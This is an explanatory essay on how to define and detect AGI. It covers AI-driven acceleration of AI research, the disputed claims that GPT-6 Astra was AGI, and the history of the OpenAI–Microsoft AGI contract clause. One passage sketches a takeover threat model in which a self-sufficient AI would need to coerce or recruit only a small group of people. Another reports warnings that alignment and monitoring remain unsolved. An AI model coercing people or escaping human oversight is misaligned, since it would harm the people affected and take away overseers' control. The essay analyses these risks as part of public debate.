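This milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might be able to run a power station, but if people had always done the maintenance, there might not be enough robots to take over. Cotra considers the dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and says that anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

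In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at more than half, while her co-author, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, puts the chance within 20 years at less than a tenth. Lee thinks robots are far worse than people at handling objects and cost much more to maintain. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge was never written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that work because automating it is profitable, and that a smart enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

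Unlike the panel, both of them know what they disagree about. They can also name evidence that would change their minds, such as how quickly robots become cheaper and more reliable. But self-sufficiency would be a poor warning sign, because nobody can run the test and Cotra expects a period when it will be unclear whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable. She calls it "a pretty late milestone" and thinks weaker versions would be more useful for policy. One would track how many people it takes to keep the AIs running, which she guesses is now in the tens of millions. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI would need to coerce or recruit only a small group.

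### What can happen inside one company

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates their main claim, that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it. They apply this even to AI that improves itself. But a company can deploy a model to its own staff, and for some purposes it needs no other users.

AI research is the clearest case. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. In one regular test, Anthropic asks a model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

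Gains on a narrow test needn't speed up research as a whole. METR tried to measure that broader effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

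Even the low estimates are a problem for the comparison with electricity. Factory owners had to reorganise their businesses around a technology that somebody else supplied, and electricity couldn't do research on better generators. An AI company is the first user of its own models, and it can use each one to help build the next. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

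There are still bottlenecks. Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and the company cites Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole. Suppose a research project takes 30 days, and AI can do 24 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. The project then takes 8.4 days. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other six days would remain, so the project could never go more than five times as fast. In general,

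maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

where p is the share of the work that AI can do. The maximum is 5 when p is 80%, 10 when it is 90% and 100 when it is 99%. So the last few per cent matter far more than the first few, and steady progress in automation could produce a sudden jump in speed near the end. That would be a kind of take-off, although experiments would still need time on computers, which would keep the real figure lower.

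Harm can also begin before a technology spreads. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in important software before the model was widely available. According to Anthropic, the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks, and fixing them became the bottleneck. An attacker needs only one copy of such a model, but defenders have to get every repair installed on every affected machine. Slow diffusion may protect workers from sudden unemployment, but here it helps the attacker. An AI that could help a small group make a biological weapon would raise the same problem.

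Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that in each of these cases a person still decides to use the system. That is true, but a few people in one company may make that decision, and everyone else might not have decades to respond.

### Does this make AGI a milestone after all?

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about self-improvement and that the world needs early warning of it. But they say definitions of AGI don't provide that warning, because AGI could arrive long before self-improving AI or long after it.

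The arrival of AGI seems to be a poor warning sign of danger. A system could automate AI research and still not meet the definition in *A Definition of AGI* or OpenAI's Charter because it lacked some unrelated skill. Another system might do most office jobs competently but be unable to help design a better model. Anyone who waited for AGI would miss the danger from the first system and might raise a false alarm about the second.

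The best argument for keeping AGI as a milestone is that the narrower thresholds might arrive together. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra observed that AI learned to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time, because developers trained it on a very broad range of material. If the dangerous abilities also arrived together, "AGI" would be a handy name for them. But it would be risky to count on this, because recent models are very uneven, and the leaders on Epoch's index still don't meet its standard for employees.

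Narrower thresholds are also disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But the two organisations disagreed about how fast research was going, which more evidence could help to settle.

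## Did AGI arrive with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026?

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can work directly in browsers, spreadsheets and other software. By the end of that weekend, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive had both said AGI was here. Neither said which definition he was using, so anyone who wants to check the claim has to choose one.

### What Brockman said

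Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, discussed AGI at a press briefing and in an interview recorded shortly before the launch, and he was bolder at the briefing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He thought people would later date the creation of AGI to around this time, and Fried reports that he added, "I think it might be about this model." But he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, and when someone asked about a formal declaration, his answer referred to a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

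Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that "in some ways" we are in the AGI era now, but that the model that crossed most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after. He sounds much like Narayanan and Kapoor when he says that OpenAI once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

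Some reports presented these remarks as a company declaration. Kagi News' summary, *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026), reports that OpenAI said Astra had crossed the AGI threshold, and defines that threshold in the words of the Charter. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) is more accurate because it attributes the claim to Brockman, but it uses OpenAI's other definition, "generally smarter than humans".

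OpenAI itself didn't declare that AGI had arrived. Its official account's launch posts listed benchmark results and didn't use the term AGI (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) treats "the AGI era" as a claim about history, not a measurement. He notes that the smartphone era began with phones that lacked many of today's features. On that reading, the AGI era could begin before anyone had built AGI. This is a fair way to understand "the AGI era", but it doesn't fit "I do think we're there", which is a claim about the present.

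### What Huang added

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reproduces the post, which also says that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more are "coming online next". The head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had called the city "the birthplace of AGI", and Huang's post was a reply.

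Huang had used at least two definitions before. One required an AI to get top scores in professional and standardised exams across many fields. The other came from the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked him in March 2026 whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI had already been achieved, according to Fortune (2026). Astra may well pass the exams, but *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Gil Luria as saying that a billion-dollar business built by an AI is still "a hypothetical". Huang's claim could therefore be true by one of his standards but unproven by the other.

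He also has a large financial interest in the answer. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and has yet to book the sale of the next 400,000 chips. He may still be right, but that interest is a good reason to want more evidence than a post on X.

### Astra against the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs a journal and a conference on AGI, published an assessment on 10 September. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compared Astra's published results with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed, going back to Alan Turing's in 1950.

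Astra did very well on some of the newer benchmarks. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Astra scored lower on ordinary work at a computer, the ability Brockman had emphasised. It got 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done by typing commands.

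There is much less evidence from the older tests. In Turing's imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The Lovelace Test asks whether a system can create something its designers can't explain. For both, AGI Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Wozniak Coffee Test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. AGI Society lists science, cybersecurity and professional work among the areas in which people have evaluated Astra, but does not list robotics, which leaves open whether Astra could pass the coffee test.

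AGI Society warns that Astra shouldn't get credit for the Navier–Stokes proof, which was another model's work. The same caution should apply to its own evidence from earlier GPT models, although it labels that evidence clearly. Astra also shouldn't be blamed for another model's failures. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI, and described having to supervise GPT-5.6 for three hours while it moved his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. This illustrates a weakness of GPT-5.6, but Astra might have done better.

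### Why many researchers said no

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. He complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question by "corporate fiat".

Marcus has his own test, which comes from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They listed ten very different tasks and agreed that an AI that could do at least eight would provide strong evidence of generality. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. In his first reaction to Astra, which a forum user reposted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus said he knew of no AI that had managed any of the ten. He also complained that OpenAI had given enthusiasts, but not sceptics, an early look at Astra.

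Some of these tasks are much harder than others. Very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, so an AI that couldn't write one might still be as capable as a person. Most children, however, can laugh at the right moments. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, but the benchmark's games are small and turn-based, and a modern commercial game would be much harder.

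Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, is confident that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra can't (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). This is a prediction, but it would be easy to check. Walsh also doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in its name.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, has a more basic objection. She doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Like Aguilera Briones, she complains that phrases such as "generally smarter than humans" don't specify the details. This is a strong objection to Brockman's claim, but it counts just as much against a confident "no", because if there is no usable definition, nobody can tell whether Astra is AGI.

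Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra. He told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The lack of a creative spark could count against calling Astra AGI, but his first point doesn't, because a human-level system needn't do anything that a person can't. According to Bauschard, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop thinks invention is the main thing missing. Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but Knoop sees no evidence yet that it can come up with new concepts or research programmes. ARC Prize plans to test for this in ARC-AGI-4.

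### A firm that said yes

The research firm Forrester disagreed with the sceptics. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies criteria that the firm had published in August 2025, 13 months before Astra. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. It expected AGI to arrive in stages, and thinks Astra has reached the first, "competent AGI".

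Tool-building is the strongest part of their case, because Astra wrote its own software libraries during a game without being asked. They think Astra only just qualifies on learning, because it lost what it had learned in a game when the run ended. Collaboration is weaker still, because Astra can ask questions to clarify a goal but doesn't adapt to someone's preferences over months as a colleague would.

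Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria in advance, but its first stage requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which leaves out most of what "general" normally means. Google DeepMind's similar-sounding "Competent AGI" covers most cognitive tasks, so Astra could reach Forrester's first stage and still be well short of DeepMind's.

### Four definitions, four answers

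| Definition | Did Astra meet it? | Best evidence that it did | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Partly | OpenAI released it to customers | Evidence that users find it generally intelligent |
| Capability threshold | Not shown | Near-perfect scores in hard mathematics and unfamiliar games | Tests of the full range of abilities, especially long-term memory |
| Economic substitution | No | It can operate ordinary office software | Better results than people in most paid work |
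| Announcement | Only if Brockman's personal view counts | "I do think we're there" | A declaration by OpenAI |

Even the product definition leaves some doubt about the date. Astra went first to a limited group of organisations, with paying ChatGPT subscribers due to follow within days. The model scored 100% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI set the released version to refuse that kind of work, so customers got less than the model could do. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was "first and foremost a model release", though he thought models and products were blurring together. The more important uncertainty is what users thought, because the impressions of a few well-known people are a poor guide to how the millions who use ChatGPT saw Astra.

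Whether Astra meets a capability threshold for AGI depends a good deal on what counts as memory. *A Definition of AGI* doesn't accept notes as a substitute for long-term memory, so Astra fails its test if it forgets what it learned once a run ends. Brockman thinks it is a detail whether a system remembers through its weights or a scratchpad, and says that scratchpads have worked surprisingly well. If he is right, giving Astra a scratchpad and a job lasting several months would settle the matter. On DeepMind's scale, Astra is surely at least Emerging AGI, since the chatbots of 2023 were, but nobody has shown that it is Competent AGI.

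Two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, beat Astra's score under ARC Prize's standard harness, which makes it harder to dismiss such results as the product of a special adapter. Their scores strengthen the evidence for quick learning in unfamiliar games but don't address the gaps in memory or physical skill.

The evidence on paid work, however, suggests that Astra was not AGI. TechRepublic noticed that OpenAI's launch materials left out GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks. The omission doesn't prove that Astra did badly, and even a perfect score wouldn't have met the Charter definition, because GDPval excludes physical work. Epoch AI's tests on its own employees' work are better evidence. Even GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which are generally stronger than the original Astra, fell short of Epoch's standard, which strengthens the case that the original was not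 AGI.

OpenAI says that Astra completes software engineering tasks at about 57% lower cost than its predecessor, but this comparison doesn't include the cost of paying a person to do them.

### What happened next

The word "AGI" had no legal or regulatory effect. The contract term that had once given it legal force was gone. The US government had examined Astra before its release, but under a voluntary scheme that gave the government no power to approve or block the model. The European Commission has the power to evaluate models only once they are on the market.

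A threshold narrower than AGI had already affected how OpenAI released Astra. In August, OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests because the model might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy. Astra did reach it, and OpenAI restricted what the released version would do. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. He argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, a concern that applies whether or not anyone calls Astra AGI.

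On the first trading day after the post, Nvidia fell 2%, while CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Luria saw CoreWeave's rise as a response to Astra, but also pointed out that Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead for the first time in about a year. Investors could have been responding to that lead, whether or not they thought Astra was AGI.

Halperin thinks real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates are a better signal. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. His rule of thumb is that each percentage point of extra growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors expected anything like the 10% growth that Satya Nadella proposed as a benchmark, real rates would rise enormously before the growth arrived, but Astra barely moved them. Halperin also cites research by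 the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have fallen slightly, on average, around major model releases. Investors can be wrong, but there is little sign that they expected Astra to transform the economy.

A fall in Nvidia's shares isn't evidence against AGI, however. Halperin thinks the arrival of real AGI could, in theory, push Nvidia's price down by raising interest rates, which would make future profits worth less today.

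### Was the vagueness deliberate?

Kagi News reports that OpenAI was preparing for a potential $850 billion share flotation when Brockman made his remarks. A vague claim is useful to a company in that position. "Welcome to the AGI era" makes a good headline, and no test result could show it to be false. If Brockman had said that Astra outperformed people at most valuable work, reporters would have asked for the GDPval score. American courts also tend to treat vague optimism as "puffery", which investors generally can't sue over, while a specific false claim can lead to costly lawsuits.

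Siegler thinks Brockman, OpenAI's president, was in effect treating AGI as a marketing term and saw no reason not to use it to the company's advantage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", which makes Brockman's welcome to the AGI era a little awkward.

The more charitable reading is that Brockman was vague because the concept of AGI is vague. He told Stratechery that people have their own definitions of AGI, which is true, and a formal declaration would have implied a precision that nobody has. OpenAI also kept the word out of its official launch posts, which would be odd if the aim was to sell shares. But Siegler found the remark flippant and expected it to feed the growing backlash against AI.

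Brockman's remarks don't settle his motive, and both readings could be partly right. But the charitable reading excuses only his refusal to define AGI for everyone else. He said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, so he must have had some standard in mind, and he could have described it in a sentence. Forrester's standard is too low, but its analysts wrote it down, so readers can see exactly where they disagree with it.

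## What happened when a contract depended on AGI?

For almost seven years, agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft contained an AGI clause, which changed what each company could use, sell and collect once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft stood to lose. The companies then rewrote their contract, so five months later, in September 2026, Greg Brockman could tell reporters that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract.

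### A licence that stopped at AGI

In 2019 OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing. In the announcement of Microsoft's first $1 billion investment, Brockman wrote that the obvious way to cover costs was to build a product, but that this would change the company's focus (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft (2019) called these technologies only "new", but Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft's role covered only technology short of AGI.

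The contract stayed secret until the spring of 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract runs to 36 pages and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter definition with "systems" changed to "a system", so a large collection of specialised programs would not count as AGI. The Charter leaves that question open, and its other ambiguities remain in the contract.

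OpenAI's non-profit board decided whether a system met the definition. Fortune (2024) quotes the company's web page on its structure, which stated that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms didn't cover such a system. If the board declared AGI, Microsoft would keep the older technology but lose any claim to the more advanced system its money had helped to build. OpenAI could use the new system for its mission or sell it to somebody else.

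The arrangement reflected how OpenAI then saw its future. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a 2018 OpenAI term sheet that advised investors to think of their money as a donation, since nobody knew "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Microsoft had reason to accept because AGI seemed remote and Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected most of the money to come from selling cloud computing, according to GeekWire.

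The clause's definition of AGI was vague, as critics usually complain, but the clause also gave OpenAI's board the power to decide whether AGI had been reached. In practice, it worked like an option for OpenAI to end part of the deal. Options are common in contracts and can work well. American courts generally expect a party with this kind of discretion to use it in good faith, so the board couldn't have declared ordinary software to be AGI, but the loose definition still gave it a lot of room.

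The board that could declare AGI wasn't fully independent of Microsoft either. Microsoft had the most to lose from a declaration, and it had some influence over who joined the board. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman without consulting Microsoft, and his return depended on an agreement about a new board. According to GeekWire, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined. Nadella said that people at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them.

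### The $100 billion test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and the new agreement reportedly set a numerical threshold for AGI. The companies didn't publish the terms, but The Information reported them in December 2024, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors.

According to the report quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

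The reported wording refers to total profits and to the ability to generate them, so a system could in principle pass before it had earned any money. Many people took the wording to mean that OpenAI had to earn the money first. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* describes the test as OpenAI generating at least $100 billion, guesses that this means annual profits, and concludes that the partnership would last more or less forever because OpenAI had never made a profit.

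But a system's ability to generate profits depends on costs, prices and competition as well as on how good the system is. The test therefore mixed what OpenAI's systems could do with the state of the market they would be sold in. If a rival gave away an equally good system, OpenAI's would lose much of its ability to generate profits, even though it worked as well as before.

The words "only when" make the profits a necessary condition, but not necessarily a sufficient one. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that the agreement kept the requirement to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and added the profits to it. On that account, a very profitable but narrow product would fail. Gary Marcus's complaint that the iPhone passed the test long ago is fair only if profits were the whole test.

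In 2023, OpenAI still decided when to declare AGI, but the new condition made an early declaration harder to defend. The most convincing way to prove that a system can generate $100 billion is to earn that much with it, and OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. The condition helped Microsoft, which would keep its rights for longer, but Fortune (2025) reports that the company still worried about a premature declaration.

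A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If so, Microsoft had less to lose if OpenAI declared AGI than OpenAI's web page implied.

### Where the figure came from

The $100 billion figure came from the "capped-profit" business that OpenAI set up under its non-profit parent in 2019, which let investors earn a return up to a generous fixed limit. Hood wrote at the time that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", and doubted that it was very constraining or very altruistic.

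Microsoft's share probably made up most of the $100 billion total. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella about a January 2023 memo in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told its board to expect a $92 billion return on a cumulative $13 billion investment. The memo and the reported test come from the same year and the figures are close, but the sources don't show how anyone reached the total.

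The number makes sense as the amount OpenAI owed its early investors. Once OpenAI had a system that could earn that much, it could pay them in full and keep the technology. But the amount it owed had nothing to do with how intelligent the system was. If Microsoft had invested half as much on the same terms, the threshold for AGI would have been roughly half as high for the same technology.

The financial threshold for AGI might also have risen every year, however good the systems were. A footnote in Smith's memo described a 20% annual increase in the return, starting in 2025. After four such increases, $92 billion would become about $191 billion. The AGI threshold would have risen at the same rate if it followed the caps.

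### An expert panel

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft took a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and the new deal removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. According to the summary both companies published (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration it made.

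A verified declaration would have affected some rights and left others alone:

| Term | What would happen once the panel verified AGI |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | It would continue through 2032 and include models made after AGI, with safety guardrails |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights, including hosting the interface that outside programmers use | They would end |
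| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | It would end, unless it had already ended in 2030 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | They would end |

Microsoft had much less to lose than in 2019, because it could go on using OpenAI's best products after AGI. Its biggest remaining risk was losing its share of OpenAI's revenue, which Reuters put at about 20%. For every $10 billion OpenAI took in, a verified declaration of AGI would have saved OpenAI about $2 billion in payments to Microsoft. As a 27% shareholder, Microsoft would have had an indirect interest in about $540 million of that saving, leaving it nearly $1.5 billion worse off.

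Under this agreement, Microsoft's access to a model depended on whether it was a product or an internal system. The terms classed models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research, and Microsoft's right to research ended at AGI. Microsoft could therefore use a generally intelligent system until 2032 if OpenAI sold it, but would lose access as soon as the panel verified AGI if OpenAI kept the system for its own staff. This would have given OpenAI a financial reason to keep its most powerful system internal, an incentive that a drafter concerned with safety would be unlikely to want.

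The panel addressed Microsoft's worry about a premature declaration, since OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the companies hadn't disclosed who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how they defined AGI. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella made clear that they didn't share a definition. Experts also disagree widely about what AGI is, so unless the private contract gave clear instructions, the choice of panelists could have decided the verdict.

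The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay within limits on computing power. The companies didn't publish the limits, but the computing power used to train a model can be measured, so they could check compliance without agreeing on what intelligence is.

According to Reuters, Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that the world hadn't changed much. The payments to Microsoft continued, so his casual remark was evidently not a declaration under the contract, though anyone who dates AGI to an announcement would count it as one.

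### Unchanged in February, gone in April

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement the same day to confirm that their own deal still stood. They wrote that the "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026), but did not give the definition.

Outsiders couldn't tell what had stayed the same in the contract, and neither could investors considering OpenAI's shares, unless they had seen the private terms. The reported 2023 test referred to the maximum profits owed to early investors, but Microsoft's returns had been uncapped since October. The contract might have kept $100 billion as a fixed number or gone back to the Charter's wording.

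Two months later, the contract stopped depending on AGI. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) both published on 27 April, OpenAI will go on paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue through 2030, though the total now has a limit. These payments are "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, though no longer exclusively, and Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company.

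The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison, a programmer who followed the clause through its versions, took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was no longer in effect. Field concluded the same in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*. Brockman's comment in September leaves little doubt that they were right.

The payments now depend on the date and the total paid so far, so no one has to decide whether OpenAI has reached AGI. The Information reported a $38 billion limit on the total, according to GeekWire. At 20% of revenue, OpenAI would reach that limit after earning $190 billion, which an accountant could verify.

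Under the old terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended both Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. The new terms freed OpenAI from exclusivity immediately but prevented a declaration from stopping its payments. Each company gave up the chance of a better outcome in exchange for more certainty.

The clause looked harmless when AGI seemed decades away, but it became a serious problem once people thought AGI might be close. Altman seems to have drawn a general lesson from this. In a CNBC interview after the February funding round, he called AGI a "near-term thing" and said OpenAI was therefore no longer making deals that stop when AGI arrives.

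### A brilliant system that loses money

Suppose OpenAI has a system that works without supervision and outperforms human experts at 70% of paid tasks. Customers pay $40 billion a year for it. OpenAI spends $30 billion a year running it and paying Microsoft 20% of the revenue, and another $25 billion on research into its successor, so the company loses $15 billion a year.

Under the 2019 contract, the losses would be irrelevant because the definition of AGI concerned work. The board could reasonably declare that the system met that definition. If it did, Microsoft would lose its claim to the system and would probably argue in court that 70% of tasks isn't "most economically valuable work" if those tasks earn less than half of all wages. But the board could instead decide not to declare AGI, perhaps because OpenAI needed another investment from Microsoft, and the same system would remain pre-AGI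 technology.

The $100 billion test would depend on a forecast. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the losses come from research, and that if the company stopped developing a successor, the system would make $10 billion a year and reach $100 billion in ten years. Microsoft's lawyers could reply that rivals would have something better within two years, so the system could generate only $20 billion before customers left. Both calculations are sensible, and the system's test scores and last year's accounts couldn't settle which is right, because the disagreement is about what other companies will do.

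OpenAI would have a strong reason to go to the panel under the October 2025 terms, because verification would end payments of $8 billion a year and cut its losses to $7 billion. The panel's decision would depend on instructions that the companies never published. Experts using the Charter's wording might pass the system, or fail it because it can't do physical work. If they had to apply the profit test, their knowledge of AI wouldn't help much, because the hard part is predicting prices and competition.

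Under the April 2026 terms, AGI would change nothing. OpenAI would keep paying $8 billion a year until 2030 or until it reached the limit, and both companies could plan for that.

### Was GPT-4 already AGI?

Microsoft might have lost rights without any declaration from OpenAI if someone else had persuaded a court that AGI had already arrived. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a rival company, claimed that GPT-4 was AGI.

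In a complaint that HackerNoon reproduced, Musk's lawyers alleged that OpenAI had "reached the threshold of AGI" and then kept the technology closed for private gain. They pointed to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and quoted Microsoft scientists who had written that it "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. The allegation threatened Microsoft's licence, because if the licence covered only pre-AGI technology and GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft had no right to sell the model.

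The quotation only weakly supports the allegation, since an incomplete version of something is usually not yet that thing. GPT-4 also fell well short of the definition in the 2019 contract. It mostly answered questions one at a time and couldn't do most people's jobs, let alone better and with little supervision.

The rule about who decides whether a system is AGI was also a problem for Musk's argument. OpenAI's web page suggested that the board decides, in which case GPT-4 was pre-AGI technology until the board said otherwise, whatever it could do. If Microsoft's rights depended instead on GPT-4's capabilities, a judge could in principle hear evidence and rule on them. When a contract leaves any doubt about which applies, outsiders are more likely to dispute it too.

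The dispute put OpenAI in an awkward position. It benefited from arguing against Musk that AGI hadn't arrived, because its partnership with Microsoft depended on that, but it might one day benefit from arguing the opposite against Microsoft. OpenAI's public descriptions of AGI were also imprecise. In its answer to Musk's suit, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans", which omits both autonomy and economically valuable work. Taken literally, that would include a chess computer, although it was only a summary in the opening of a legal document and the lawyers surely didn't intend it as a full definition.

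The trial took place in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, but the jury never had to decide what AGI is. The Information reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors that this wasn't a technical case. The question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, a duty to use donated money for the charity's purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued in closing that the trust arose when Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and that OpenAI breached it by moving to a for-profit business. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft denied wrongdoing and called the suit harassment meant to help Musk's own AI company.

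The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict is not a ruling that GPT-4 wasn't AGI, and it doesn't show how a court would have read the AGI clause, which no longer existed by then.

In a May 2023 message, Musk told Altman he was worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". Someone with that worry might have wanted the 2019 clause, which in theory prevented such control by excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence.

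### Money from Amazon

The February 2026 funding round may have created another deal that depends on AGI. Reuters confirms that Amazon contributed a large share of the $110 billion round. It also cites a report by The Information that Amazon's contribution "could hang on" whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. The February joint statement mentions the partnership with Amazon but not this condition, which remains unconfirmed. Reuters doesn't say how the deal would define AGI or who would apply the definition.

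If the report is accurate, the arrangement would be safer than the Microsoft clause because either going public or reaching AGI would trigger Amazon's payment. Anyone can see whether a company has gone public. If OpenAI did that first, Amazon would have to pay, and nobody would need to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The vague AGI condition would matter only if the public share sale came late or never happened.

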